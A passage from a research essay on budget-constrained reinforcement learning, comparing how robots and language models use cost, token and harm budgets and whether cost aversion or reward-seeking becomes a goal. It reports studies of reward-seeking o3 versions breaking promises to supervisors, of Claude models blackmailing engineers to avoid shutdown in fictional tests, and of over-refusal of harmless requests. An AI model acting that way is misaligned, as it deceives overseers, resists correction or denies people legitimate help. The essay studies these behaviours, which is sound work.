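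A better test gives an agent a budget for something that brings it little or no reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires came close to this on a harder version of the driving task, with separate budgets for entering hazardous areas, touching vases and moving vases. When they raised only the budget for touching vases from 0 to 25, the average cost from touching them rose from 0.34 to 0.38. They conclude that the agent does not spend budget it cannot use.

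This result needs careful interpretation because touching a vase tends to move it, and the budget for moving vases was still zero. But with all three budgets raised to 25, the cost of contact was still only 2.2. The costs of entering hazards and moving vases rose to 13.7 and 14.3, and the return rose from about zero to 16.4. The agent used less than a tenth of its contact budget but more than half of each of the other two, which opened up faster routes to the goal.

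## What do language models trained under budgets do with them?

Language models trained under a resource budget generally use more of the resource when the budget is larger, mainly on tasks where the extra helps. There is less evidence about models trained under a limit on harm. Their average harmfulness sometimes settles at the limit and sometimes falls well below it, and errors in measuring harm can produce either result.

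A resource budget caps something the model needs for its work and that can be counted exactly, such as tokens (the fragments of text it generates), turns or calls to software tools. A harm limit caps the average score that a second, trained model gives to the responses, which is an estimate of how harmful they are.

### Budgets stated in the prompt

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to work within a stated budget. Most of the experiments used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent runs errands by writing Python code over several turns. Budgets there limited turns (called steps), generated tokens or API calls, which are requests that code sends to an app. The other experiments used BabyAI, a grid of rooms and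 doors described in text, with budgets that limited turns.

Each policy handled one environment and one type of resource. Each training episode had a budget drawn from six values, which ranged from 10 to 29 steps for the larger model. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw how much remained after each turn. The experimenters could change a trained agent's budget by editing the prompt, so its response to the change is evidence about the policy itself.

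One training reward gave 1 for a completed task and ignored the budget. Ten others also depended on resource use. Agents trained on task reward alone used about the same amount of resources whatever budget the prompt stated, although they used more on harder tasks. Under the budget-dependent rewards, agents generally used more steps and tokens as the stated budget and the difficulty of the task increased, most clearly on hard tasks. The number of API calls rose sharply with difficulty but changed little with the budget.

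This is more consistent with treating the budget as a side condition than with a tendency to spend for its own sake. An agent with that tendency would make more API calls whenever its budget allowed, on easy tasks as readily as on hard ones. The extra spending also seems to have been useful, since agents that spent more generally completed more tasks. In one BabyAI episode with a budget of seven turns, the agent planned a route that it expected to take at most five, then finished in four and left the other three unused.

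Three of the better policies also made more API calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The agent trained on task reward alone made about one call per step at every budget.

The prompts may explain part of this. They included advice to combine calls for agents with a step budget, and advice not to make a call "just in case" for agents with an API budget. That advice may be why API calls stayed flat as the budget rose. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on task reward alone received the same text and hardly adjusted their usage to the budget. Lamb and colleagues did not test the prompts without the advice, so the separate effects of wording and reward are unknown.

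### Three ways to penalise spending

Three of the ten rewards treat the limit very differently. Gate rewards a completed task only if the agent stayed within budget. Gate-Neg does the same but gives −1 if the agent exceeded it. Linear-Cost subtracts a fixed amount for every unit used, starting with the first, and the deductions total half the value of a completed task when the agent reaches its budget.

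| Outcome | Gate | Gate-Neg | Linear-Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with half the budget | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Success with the whole budget | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure with half the budget | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Success at 20% over budget | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Failure at 20% over budget | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Mean regret, percentage points | 3.33 | 6.00 | 3.75 |

Regret here is the gap between a reward's within-budget success rate and the best rate any of the ten rewards achieved at the same budget. Lamb and colleagues averaged this gap over all budgets and over eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

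Gate is the closest of the three to a pure side condition, and it did well. Gate-Neg agents generally stayed within budget more reliably but completed fewer tasks within it. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty may make agents hesitate near the limit and give up some successes to avoid violations.

A calculation supports this. Suppose an agent is close to its limit with the task unfinished. It can stop, which counts as a failure within budget, or continue. If it continues, it finishes in time with probability q and otherwise overspends. Under Gate, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns q on average, so the agent should always continue. Under Gate-Neg, continuing earns q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above one half, so an agent with a 40 per cent chance of finishing in time should stop.

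The hesitant agent would be avoiding only the penalty at the limit, because Gate-Neg doesn't penalize cost within the budget. It would still look as if it were avoiding cost for its own sake, since it gives up a real chance of success. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

Linear-Cost has no special penalty for exceeding the budget. A success at 20 per cent over budget earns 0.4, while any failure within budget earns zero or less. The stated budget only sets the penalty per step, which is 0.05 for a budget of 10 and 0.02 for a budget of 25. Because this penalty shrinks as the budget grows, an agent that maximised this reward would take more steps under a larger budget even though it never treated the budget as a limit. An increase in steps with the budget therefore can't show by itself whether an agent has learned to respect a limit or only to respond to a per-step penalty.

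The ranking of the rewards is also uncertain because most of the policies came from a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues trained policies on one of the other rewards with three random seeds, success rates at intermediate budgets differed by about ten points between seeds. The 0.42-point gap between Gate and Linear-Cost is too small to matter, and the 2.67-point gap between Gate and Gate-Neg has no confidence interval.

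### Does answer length settle at a token budget?

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a moving multiplier to enforce a budget on the average length of a model's answers to mathematics problems. At all four budgets tried, average length dropped below the budget during training and then stayed near it. In later tests, the answers were mostly longer. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, on the harder competition problems of AIME 2024, and across four problem sets including those two.

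| Token budget | Length on MATH | Length on AIME | Average length, four sets | Average accuracy, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,049 | 2,665 | 1,643 | 47.1% |
| 1,500 | 1,353 | 3,458 | 2,119 | 48.3% |
| 1,750 | 1,516 | 3,803 | 2,410 | 49.1% |
| 2,000 | 1,556 | 3,976 | 2,462 | 50.3% |

The excess could come from differences between training and the tests, so it doesn't show that the model ignored its limit. The budget applied to the average over the training problems, and the test sets had a different mix of difficulty. Training also cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. The multiplier no longer operated in the tests, which left only a learned habit of writing answers of a certain length, longer for harder problems.

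The extra tokens seem to have improved accuracy somewhat. Doubling the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens added 819 tokens to the average answer and 3.2 points to accuracy. Before this training, the original model averaged 5,176 tokens, 2,714 more than the model trained with the 2,000-token budget, but its accuracy of 51.1 per cent was only 0.8 points higher. If the budget is binding and extra tokens bring diminishing returns, one would expect the average length to be near the budget.

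Some of the length may still be padding. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no length budget, produced answers of 3,484 tokens with 48.4 per cent accuracy. Its answers were longer and less accurate than those of the model trained with a budget of 2,000. When the multiplier is zero, *LACONIC* trains the same way as ordinary reinforcement learning, so nothing removes unnecessary words from answers that are short enough.

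Liu and colleagues first penalized every token, and early in training the answers collapsed into extremely short, degenerate text. They therefore penalized only the tokens above the budget, which prevented the collapse.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), probably contributed to it. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem, compares their scores and divides the differences by their spread. If two correct answers have 900 and 1,100 tokens, any penalty on length gives the shorter one a higher score, and the division makes even a tiny difference as large as a big one. The pressure to shorten answers is therefore the same whether λ is 0.001 or 0.3. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, a penalty only on tokens over the budget gives both answers the same score and removes that pressure.

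They also capped λ so that a correct answer over the budget always scores higher than a wrong answer within it. Gate-Neg has the opposite ranking. With the cap, attempting a long solution can still be worthwhile for a model near its limit.

### From token counts to harmfulness scores

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to apply this type of constraint to harmful responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses r for the reward model's helpfulness score, c for the cost model's harmfulness score, and d for the upper limit on average cost. Training also penalizes the new model's distance from the original one, with strength β.

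That last penalty changes the form of the optimum. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the best policy for a given λ. For a prompt x and a response y,

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp[(r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β],

where π_ref is the original model. If λ equals β and two responses have the same reward, one extra unit of cost makes a response about 2.7 times less likely relative to the other. The discount applies to every unit of cost, and no response is allowed or forbidden because of its position relative to d. The threshold affects the policy only through λ.

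The distance penalty also removes the tie that made a fixed λ unreliable for the two-route robot. As λ rises, average cost falls smoothly, at a rate equal to the average within-prompt variance of cost, divided by β. So as long as responses vary in cost, each λ gives one best policy with its own average cost, and a designer can search for the λ that makes this average equal d.

The paper applies this search to models that choose the best of several sampled responses. At the calibrated λ, the average cost was at the limit. A smaller λ put it over the limit, and a larger one reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. This is clear evidence that harmfulness can stop at a threshold, but the evidence is about the selection rule, since the method never changes the model's weights.

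The result also depended on which model measured harm. When GPT-4o-mini rated the selected responses, its harmlessness ratings barely changed with λ. The paper suggests that GPT-4o-mini may have combined helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgment of quality, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models.

Unlike a count of bumps or tokens, the learned cost in this study has no natural zero. The cost model learned from comparisons between pairs of responses, which determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but it could make a loose threshold strict or a strict one impossible to meet. Someone has to check a threshold against labelled responses to find out what rate of harm it allows.

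Learned costs can also be negative. Three responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 3 average zero, so very cautious answers to some prompts can offset a harmful answer to another. A robot can't offset its bumps this way, because the number of bumps in a shift can't be negative.

### Harm rates under three limits

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) directly compared several harm budgets while keeping the budget for refusals of harmless requests at 10 per cent. Han trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, which answers requests that combine text and images. A separate scorer estimated the probability that a response gave real help with a harmful request, and the probability that the model had refused a harmless one. An independent language model judged the final responses on prompts not used in training.

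| Harm budget | Harm estimate at end of training | Final λ for harm | Judged harm on new prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0 | 12.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 15% | 0 | 12.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.42 | 7.6% | 3% |
| 5% | 9% | 3.78 | 6.5% | 3% |

The loosest budget behaved like a slack constraint. λ rose at first but returned to zero by step 53 of 80 and stayed there. On new prompts, the resulting model gave about as many harmful responses as the one trained with no budget.

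Under the 10 per cent budget, the model's harm rate on new prompts was 7.6 per cent, but this doesn't show that the model was more cautious than its budget required. The harm estimate used to control training ended at 12 per cent, slightly above the budget. Han had selected training prompts on which the original model sometimes gave harmful help and sometimes didn't, so they weren't representative of the new prompts. Training stopped before the model met the 5 per cent budget.

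On harmful prompts, this design also keeps rewarding the model for reducing harm after it meets its budget, because the basic reward is 1 minus the estimated probability of harm. The budget adds to this incentive. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, the reward model scores helpfulness, and the training objective gives cost no separate weight when λ is zero.

### When harm falls well below the limit

Errors in the scorer can push the true rate of harm above or below the budget. If training settles with λ above zero and below its cap, the estimated rate equals the budget, so the true rate equals the budget minus the scorer's average error. With a budget of 10 per cent, the true rate would be 6 per cent if the scorer overstated harm by 4 percentage points, and 14 per cent if it understated harm by the same amount.

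Han found a larger error in the scoring of refusals. A scorer built from an open language model estimated that 18 per cent of harmless requests were refused, when the labelled rate was 2 per cent. Training therefore treated the 10 per cent refusal budget as permanently exceeded and kept increasing the penalty on refusing. This penalty worked against the harm budget, and judged harm was 11.9 per cent, only slightly below the 13.1 per cent without budgets. After a correction based on labelled responses, judged harm fell to 6.1 per cent.

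Correcting the scores in another version of the training method reduced harm to 4.8 per cent. In one run with corrected scores, the harm rate measured from labels was 3.2 per cent over the last 20 training steps, well below the budget of 10 per cent. At the end of the corrected runs, λ averaged about 1.9 in one version of the method and 2.5 in the other. At a measured harm rate of 3.2 per cent, the update rule lowers λ by only 0.034 per step, so λ would need more than 50 further steps to reach zero, and the whole run lasted 80. Part of the budget may therefore have gone unused because λ had not had time to fall. Longer training would show whether harm rises back towards the limit or the basic reward keeps it low.

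A multiplier can also rise without changing behaviour. On a harmful prompt, the combined score in Han's set-up is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability of harm. Standard GRPO divides differences in score by their spread, which cancels the factor 1 + λ. In Han's runs with standard GRPO, λ climbed above 3, but harm averaged 10.2 per cent, no better than the 8.9 per cent without a budget. The penalty never changed the training signal, so a model that misses its limit in this way hasn't learned to disregard it.

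### Do refusals of harmless requests rise?

Refusing is the easiest way for a language model to comply with a harm limit. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that it is easy to get a policy that refuses anything potentially unsafe if usefulness doesn't matter. They also say Safe RLHF often suffers from "exaggerated safety behaviors", meaning harmless but unhelpful responses.

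In theory, a limit on a well-measured cost gives a model no incentive to refuse harmless requests. If a helpful answer to a harmless question has zero cost, refusing loses reward without lowering the cost. A learned cost score can create an incentive, because it may be slightly lower for a bland answer than for a useful one. While λ is positive, training rewards the lower cost on every prompt.

Han's measurements show little of this effect. As the harm budget tightened from 20 to 5 per cent, refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.9 to 53.9 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones stayed between 2 and 3 per cent. The harmless test had 100 prompts, so each percentage point is one response. With the corrected scores, refusals of harmless requests averaged 4 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent under standard GRPO without a budget. On a larger set of 400 harmless prompts, they were at most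 2 per cent.

These low rates don't show that a harm limit alone keeps a model helpful, because the basic reward favoured useful answers and penalised refusals on harmless prompts. When Han removed the refusal budget from one run with uncorrected scores, the refusal rate was still only 3 per cent, which suggests that the basic reward was mainly responsible for keeping refusals low.

The refusal budget is also a small test of whether models use up an allowance that brings no reward. The models could refuse up to 10 per cent of harmless requests without violating the budget, but refusing would have lowered their reward, and they left most of the budget unused. With corrected scores, the multiplier for refusals stayed at or near zero, so the limit itself did not keep refusals low.

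When Han gave the original model a written instruction to decline harmful requests, harm fell from 17.1 to 5.0 per cent, but the model also refused 25 of the 100 harmless requests. Training under a budget reduced harm to about the same level with far fewer needless refusals.

The same experiments also tested fixed values of λ. Holding λ at 1.42, its final value in the run with a 10 per cent budget, left harm at 12.0 per cent. Holding it near 2, its peak in that run, gave 8.1 per cent, close to the result under the budget. The distance penalty makes a fixed λ sufficient in theory, but in a run of 80 steps, much of the reduction in harm evidently came from the earlier, higher values of λ.

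### Limits on a proxy reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used limits to address a different problem. A reward model only approximates what people want, so training a language model to raise its score too far can make the responses worse. They looked for the score at which this happens and used it as a threshold.

Their experiments trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate average of text-quality measures stood in for human judgement. When training maximised either proxy alone, that average rose at first and then fell.

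They then tried three kinds of limit:

- With "at least" limits, the model had to reach both thresholds while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. It did so, but the intent score kept rising past its threshold.
- With "at most" limits, the model maximised the proxy rewards under a cap on each. Both scores stayed below their caps, and quality was worse than under the other two kinds of limit.
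- With exact targets, the multiplier could become negative and penalise scores above the threshold. The scores settled near their targets, and quality was slightly better than with "at least" limits.

The first result is how a side condition should work. Once the score is high enough, λ falls to zero, and the score can still drift upwards for other reasons. The designers wanted the score to stop rising, so a target suited them better.

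The model's objective was to raise the scores that the "at most" limits capped, so the unused room under those limits isn't evidence of restraint. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the poor result to unstable training. With exact targets, thresholds set 10 per cent too low or too high also reduced quality. Leaving the allowance unused is a loss when the limit is on a proxy reward, but a designer who limits harm would usually welcome it.

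### How far token budgets bear on harm limits

Token budgets and harm budgets both restrict something that can earn reward. Extra tokens help with hard problems, and complying with a harmful request can raise a helpfulness score. The training methods are also largely the same, so the evidence from token budgets supports some predictions about harm. If the limit is binding, average harm should move towards it. A penalty on every unit of harm should keep reducing harm even after the model is within the limit, and a severe penalty for crossing the limit should keep models some distance below it.

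Evidence about what trained models do with an allowance is harder to transfer. Lamb and colleagues' agents could read their remaining budget and work out the cost of the next step. Han's models received neither number and learned to respond under a changing penalty, so their harm rates are mainly evidence about the training procedure.

Models also responded differently to instructions about budgets and instructions about harm. In AppWorld, a stated budget hardly affected how much an agent spent unless training had rewarded it for complying. By contrast, an instruction to decline harmful requests immediately changed the behaviour of Han's original model, which also declined many harmless ones. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a model told it may cause a small amount of harm might respond more to the mention of harm than to the amount allowed. None of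 these experiments tested that possibility by stating a harm budget in the prompt and varying it.

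## Could cost avoidance become a goal in its own right?

An agent could learn to avoid cost because a multiplier penalised cost, then keep avoiding it after the penalty is gone. It would turn down useful work to avoid a bump that its budget allows. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, but the argument for expecting it has weak steps, and some are weaker under one training method than another.

The argument runs as follows:

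1. While the multiplier λ is positive, the policy trains on reward minus λ times cost. Of two policies with the same reward, the one with the lower cost scores higher.
2. Training strengthens whatever dispositions produce high scores.
3. An agent that treats the limit as a side condition and an agent with a standing aversion to cost can behave identically in training, so their scores don't separate them.
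4. When training ends, λ stops moving, and nothing corrects an agent that avoids more cost than it needs to.
5. An aversion has no saturation point, so an agent that acquired one would keep cutting cost where a side-condition agent would stop.

### When does training reward an aversion?

Training favours cutting cost only while the Lagrange multiplier λ is above zero, and λ can fall to zero when the budget is slack. A penalty that applies only to cost above the limit creates no pressure to cut cost within the budget. The concern that cost avoidance could become a goal in its own right therefore applies to agents trained under a binding budget with a penalty on every unit of cost.

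Even there, training weakens a strong aversion to cost. Suppose an agent acts as if it maximised reward minus m times cost, where m is the weight it has learned to give cost. If m is 2, the two-route robot under a budget of 1 always takes the slow route, because the fast route earns 4 more reward but its 4 extra units of cost count as 8. Its cost is then below the budget, so λ drops to zero and a fast trip scores 10 against 6 for a slow one. Any fast trip the robot tries now makes further fast trips more likely, and the aversion fades. If m is 0.5, the robot always takes the fast route, and λ rises until training penalises that too. Only a value of m close to λ* = 1 persists under training.

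So a binding budget could plausibly instil a moderate aversion to cost, with each unit of cost weighing roughly as much as the extra reward the agent could earn by incurring it. Such an agent would still accept bumps when the reward was high enough. Its aversion could be terminal yet fairly weak, unlike that of the robot that parks in a corner all day.

A moving λ could prevent even a moderate aversion to cost from forming, depending on how far it moves, because it rewards no stable trade-off between reward and cost. In the training example with a step size of 0.1, λ ended up cycling between 0.9 and 1.2, and a fixed internal weight of 1.05 on cost would have stayed within 0.15 of λ during that cycle. If λ swung between 0 and 10, no fixed weight would stay close to it. Methods that make λ settle give a stable aversion more time to form, because they keep the penalty steady. With the bonus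 for randomness described earlier, λ comes to rest at about 1.11, and every later update penalises cost at that rate.

The correction at low λ can also fail, because it works only on actions that the agent still tries. If a robot takes the fast route on one trip in 10,000 and each round of training has 100 trips, it will try that route about once in 100 rounds. λ stays at zero while cost is under the budget, so the correction should happen eventually, but training may end first. This may have happened to the HalfCheetah agent that kept its cost below 0.1 under a budget of 25 and apparently missed reward by doing so. Early penalties could have pushed it into a slower gait, after which it tried faster ones too rarely to switch back. It may also never have found a faster gait.

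The two dispositions look alike only while the training conditions stay the same. Suppose the robot can read its budget, and training alternates between budgets of 1 and 5, each with its own multiplier. A robot that treats both limits as side conditions earns 7 under the budget of 1 and 10 under the budget of 5. A robot with a fixed internal penalty of 1.1 per unit of cost takes the slow route under both and earns 6 each time. This difference in reward pushes training toward the side-condition robot. The push is much weaker with a single fixed budget, because the agent never meets a situation in which cost has stopped mattering.

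When training ends, the saved policy contains what the network has learned but not λ, so there is no λ to freeze. Training also stops correcting all of the agent's habits, so any existing aversion to costs would last, but this is not evidence that one formed.

### A goal or a set of habits?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward is a mechanism that changes an agent's network, so an agent whose behaviour scored well needn't come to want what was scored. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network has been processing rubbish and bins, not the button, so training strengthens the computations that deal with rubbish and bins rather than any tendency to seek the button.

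The same account applies to penalties. When the delivery robot hits a shelf, its network has been processing the shelf, the robot's speed and the angle of its turn, and training makes similar turns near similar shelves less likely. Enough of these updates could produce a robot that slows down at corners and keeps left in the workshop without representing cost in general. In a new building, this robot might slow down at empty corners, which would look like an aversion to cost. It might also knock over a type of ornament it had never encountered, which a real aversion to breakage would tend to prevent.

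Training that selects for low cost may not produce agents that care about low cost. Turner rejects the general inference from what training selects for to what agents care about. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks the goal. In the robot's case, if every fragile object in training stands on a grey shelf, an agent that avoids grey shelves has the same record as one that avoids breakages.

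In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents' behaviour generalises. An agent trained on a benchmark with clearly marked hazard areas may therefore have learned to avoid the markings.

Turner's argument counts against a robot that wants a low cost reading, but it doesn't address the more natural worry, that a robot might avoid breaking things as an end in itself. He expects agents to end up optimising something that went along with reward in the past, such as rubbish being put away. By the same reasoning, a robot penalised for broken vases could come to value intact vases. It would not care about its cost counter, but it would still have a terminal aversion to breakage, and that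 aversion would have no threshold at 25.

He also limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and says he has not analysed pretrained language models. He makes a concession that bears directly on cost, which is that in a broad curriculum, training reinforces each task-specific habit only on its own task but can reinforce thinking about reward on all of them.

### What does training instil in language models?

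*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns that concession into a small mathematical model. It divides an AI model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how the attempt will be scored, which it calls reward-seeking, and those that don't. Whichever kind scores better becomes more common, and each kind improves with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts with an advantage that the direct approach doesn't quickly erase, or if it improves so much faster that it catches up. As the number of tasks grows, reward-seeking becomes more likely to dominate, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The essay acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic and that reward-seeking need not develop at all, since an AI model could in the limit memorise a good action for every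 situation.

The essay points out that most of the analysis would apply to any general pattern that helps on a large share of training tasks. An aversion to breakage is such a pattern if the robot trains in many buildings under one cost function. In a single building, a few local habits are enough to avoid breakage. If one cost function carries over between tasks, as Ray and colleagues hoped, a general aversion has an advantage over local habits.

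Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and checks it against several training pipelines. The paper predicts, in agreement with the essay, that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

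Varied training may therefore produce a disposition that the original worry overlooks, which is reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent would avoid cost only to the extent that it believed the grader, the process that scores its outputs, was penalizing it. During training, the agent would appear to have either an aversion to cost or a side condition on it, depending on λ. After training, its behaviour would depend on what it believed about the grader.

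Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found this sort of dependence in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

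| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A set of 14 coding evaluations showed a similar trend, using trivial style choices such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more, while their response to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little or not at all, so they had not just become easier to sway with documents in general.

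In the promise test, honesty restricts how the model completes its task. For the late version, that restriction was close to purely instrumental, since the model mostly followed it when it believed the grader valued honesty and mostly broke it otherwise. This is the opposite of a restriction becoming a goal. But the run had no safety training, so the result doesn't show what happens to a restriction that training has enforced with a cost. Højmark and colleagues also don't try to distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from those that seek it as a means to something else.

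The finding may be specific to some models or training runs. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

A further question is how far a learned restraint spreads beyond the cases in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses misbehaviour by older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, although advising people is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

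A cost penalty resembles the direct kind of training because it penalizes particular actions in particular situations without giving reasons. If the comparison holds, cost training is more likely to produce narrow habits than a general goal of avoiding harm. Designers might regret that, because an aversion that spread to new situations would cover harms nobody had put in the cost function, although it would also make the agent use less of its budget than it could.

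### When a reward function treats means as ends

A means can also become an end in the reward function before any agent has trained on it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study reward functions that reward both what people want and the steps that usually lead to it. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that concludes she likes vegetables will cook more of them, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

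The paper's formal example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it enters the instrumental state, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or about 0.97 when ε = 0.01 and M = 100. The worst policy goes to the instrumental state and stays there, averaging −1 per step.

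The value of a state measures how much future reward it leads to under the best policy, compared with the average. With these numbers, the instrumental state is worth about 97 more than the common state and the terminal state about 99 more, since an agent in the instrumental state is one move from the prize. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

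(1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where β, the degree of conflation, is above zero and at most one.

Suppose β is 0.03, so the function is 97 per cent correct. If the common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state now gives a reward of −0.97 + 2.91 = 1.94 per step. The agent therefore stays there, because continuing round the circuit would average only about 1.00 per step. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. With these values of ε and M, the agent starts to prefer staying when β is just over 2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to this outcome.

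The proof covers only the three-state example, but the paper identifies two features that should make other environments vulnerable. One is a high-reward state that is hard to revisit, and the other is an easily revisited state that gives little reward itself but leads to high reward. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

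Learned reward functions are prone to this mistake. In the standard method, people compare short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they judge only what happens within each clip. If they also consider where a clip is heading, the learned reward includes some of the value of what follows. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, when each comparison is between single steps from the same state, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

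That part carries over to learned costs, such as the harmfulness model in Safe RLHF, which is also trained on human comparisons. If people mark down a clip of a robot passing close to a vase because it might hit the vase, the cost model will assign a cost to closeness as though it were damage. The budget then limits closeness, and the robot will avoid vases it was never going to touch. Learned costs can also be negative, so if judges preferred clips in which the robot backs away from a vase, it might gain by approaching and backing away repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar loop in which an agent that is rewarded for steps towards being shut down keeps running to collect more reward.

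When designers count costs directly, the resemblance is only an analogy. The theorem doesn't apply because the penalty, λ times cost, is not a share of the value function. The three-state example also differs from the worry about budgets. In the example, the agent does exactly what its reward function specifies, and the error is in that function, whereas the worry is that an agent might keep a goal after the signal behind it is gone.

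A slight aversion to cost also does much less damage than slight conflation. Suppose a trained agent maximises reward minus m times cost. Its policy then scores at least as well on that measure as the best policy within the budget d, so the reward it gives up is at most m times the cost it saves. If costs are never negative, it can save at most d, so it loses at most m × d. With m at 1.1 and a budget of 1, the two-route robot loses 1 unit of reward, within the bound of 1.1. In the three-state example, a 3 per cent error turned the best outcome into the worst, because the value function carried the size of the prize back into a state that gives no reward. An aversion to cost causes a large loss only if m is large, as it might be if training ended while λ was still at 99 after a period with a budget that no policy could meet.

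### Could the agent treat the limit as an entitlement?

The opposite worry is that an agent learns to treat its budget as something it is owed, and so uses it all up.

Training supports a drive to incur cost for its own sake less directly than it supports an aversion to cost. While λ is zero or positive, cost never raises the shaped reward, so incurring it for its own sake never scores better than avoiding it. Training can still strengthen behaviour that earns reward and happens to incur cost, such as passing close to shelves. A robot that had always saved time this way might keep doing it after the parcels ran out. An agent that can read its remaining budget might similarly learn to hurry whenever the figure is above zero, as some of the walking robots did when they ran at unsafe speeds early in an episode. Training would have rewarded both habits for their speed, though to an observer they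 would look like entitlement.

Exact targets like those in the GPT-2 experiments are an exception, because a negative multiplier turns the penalty on cost into a bonus. If the robot's designer treated d as an exact target and λ fell to −0.5, the fast route would score 12, and a route with the same reward of 10 but a cost of 9 would score 14.5. Training would then favour routes that added cost without adding reward, until cost reached the target.

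When the limit is binding, one more unit of budget is worth λ* in reward, so any agent that could influence its own limit would have an ordinary reason to raise it. Wanting a larger budget is therefore not in itself a sign of entitlement. But when the budget is slack, a larger one adds no reward, so an agent that still tried to raise its limit would be treating the allowance as valuable in itself.

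### Tests that would tell the dispositions apart

Because the dispositions can coincide in training, the tests have to change something afterwards and leave the policy's weights alone.

One test is to offer the robot a lower cost for the same reward. With a budget of 5, it chooses between a route that earns 10 at a cost of 4 and another that earns 10 at a cost of 3. An averse robot should consistently take the second, whereas a side-condition robot has no preference. Since an indifferent robot may favour one route by habit, the experimenter should repeat the choice with the positions swapped. The test is more precise if the cheaper route also earns slightly less. A robot that weighs one unit of cost as heavily as 1.1 units of reward will give up to 1.1 units of reward to avoid one unit of cost, while a side-condition robot will give up none. The loss of reward at which the robot switches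 routes measures the strength of its aversion.

The Safety Gymnasium results of Moghimi and Ávila Pires can serve as a rough test of this kind, though the experiments weren't designed as one. Their HalfCheetah policy gained about one point of return, out of some 3,000, for each extra unit of cost it incurred, so any aversion it had to cost was very weak. The Ant policy incurred more cost for no measurable gain, which is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion. However, both policies were penalized only for cost above the budget, so training did nothing to reinforce an aversion to cost within it. Applying the same test to policies penalized for every unit of cost would be more informative about the original worry.

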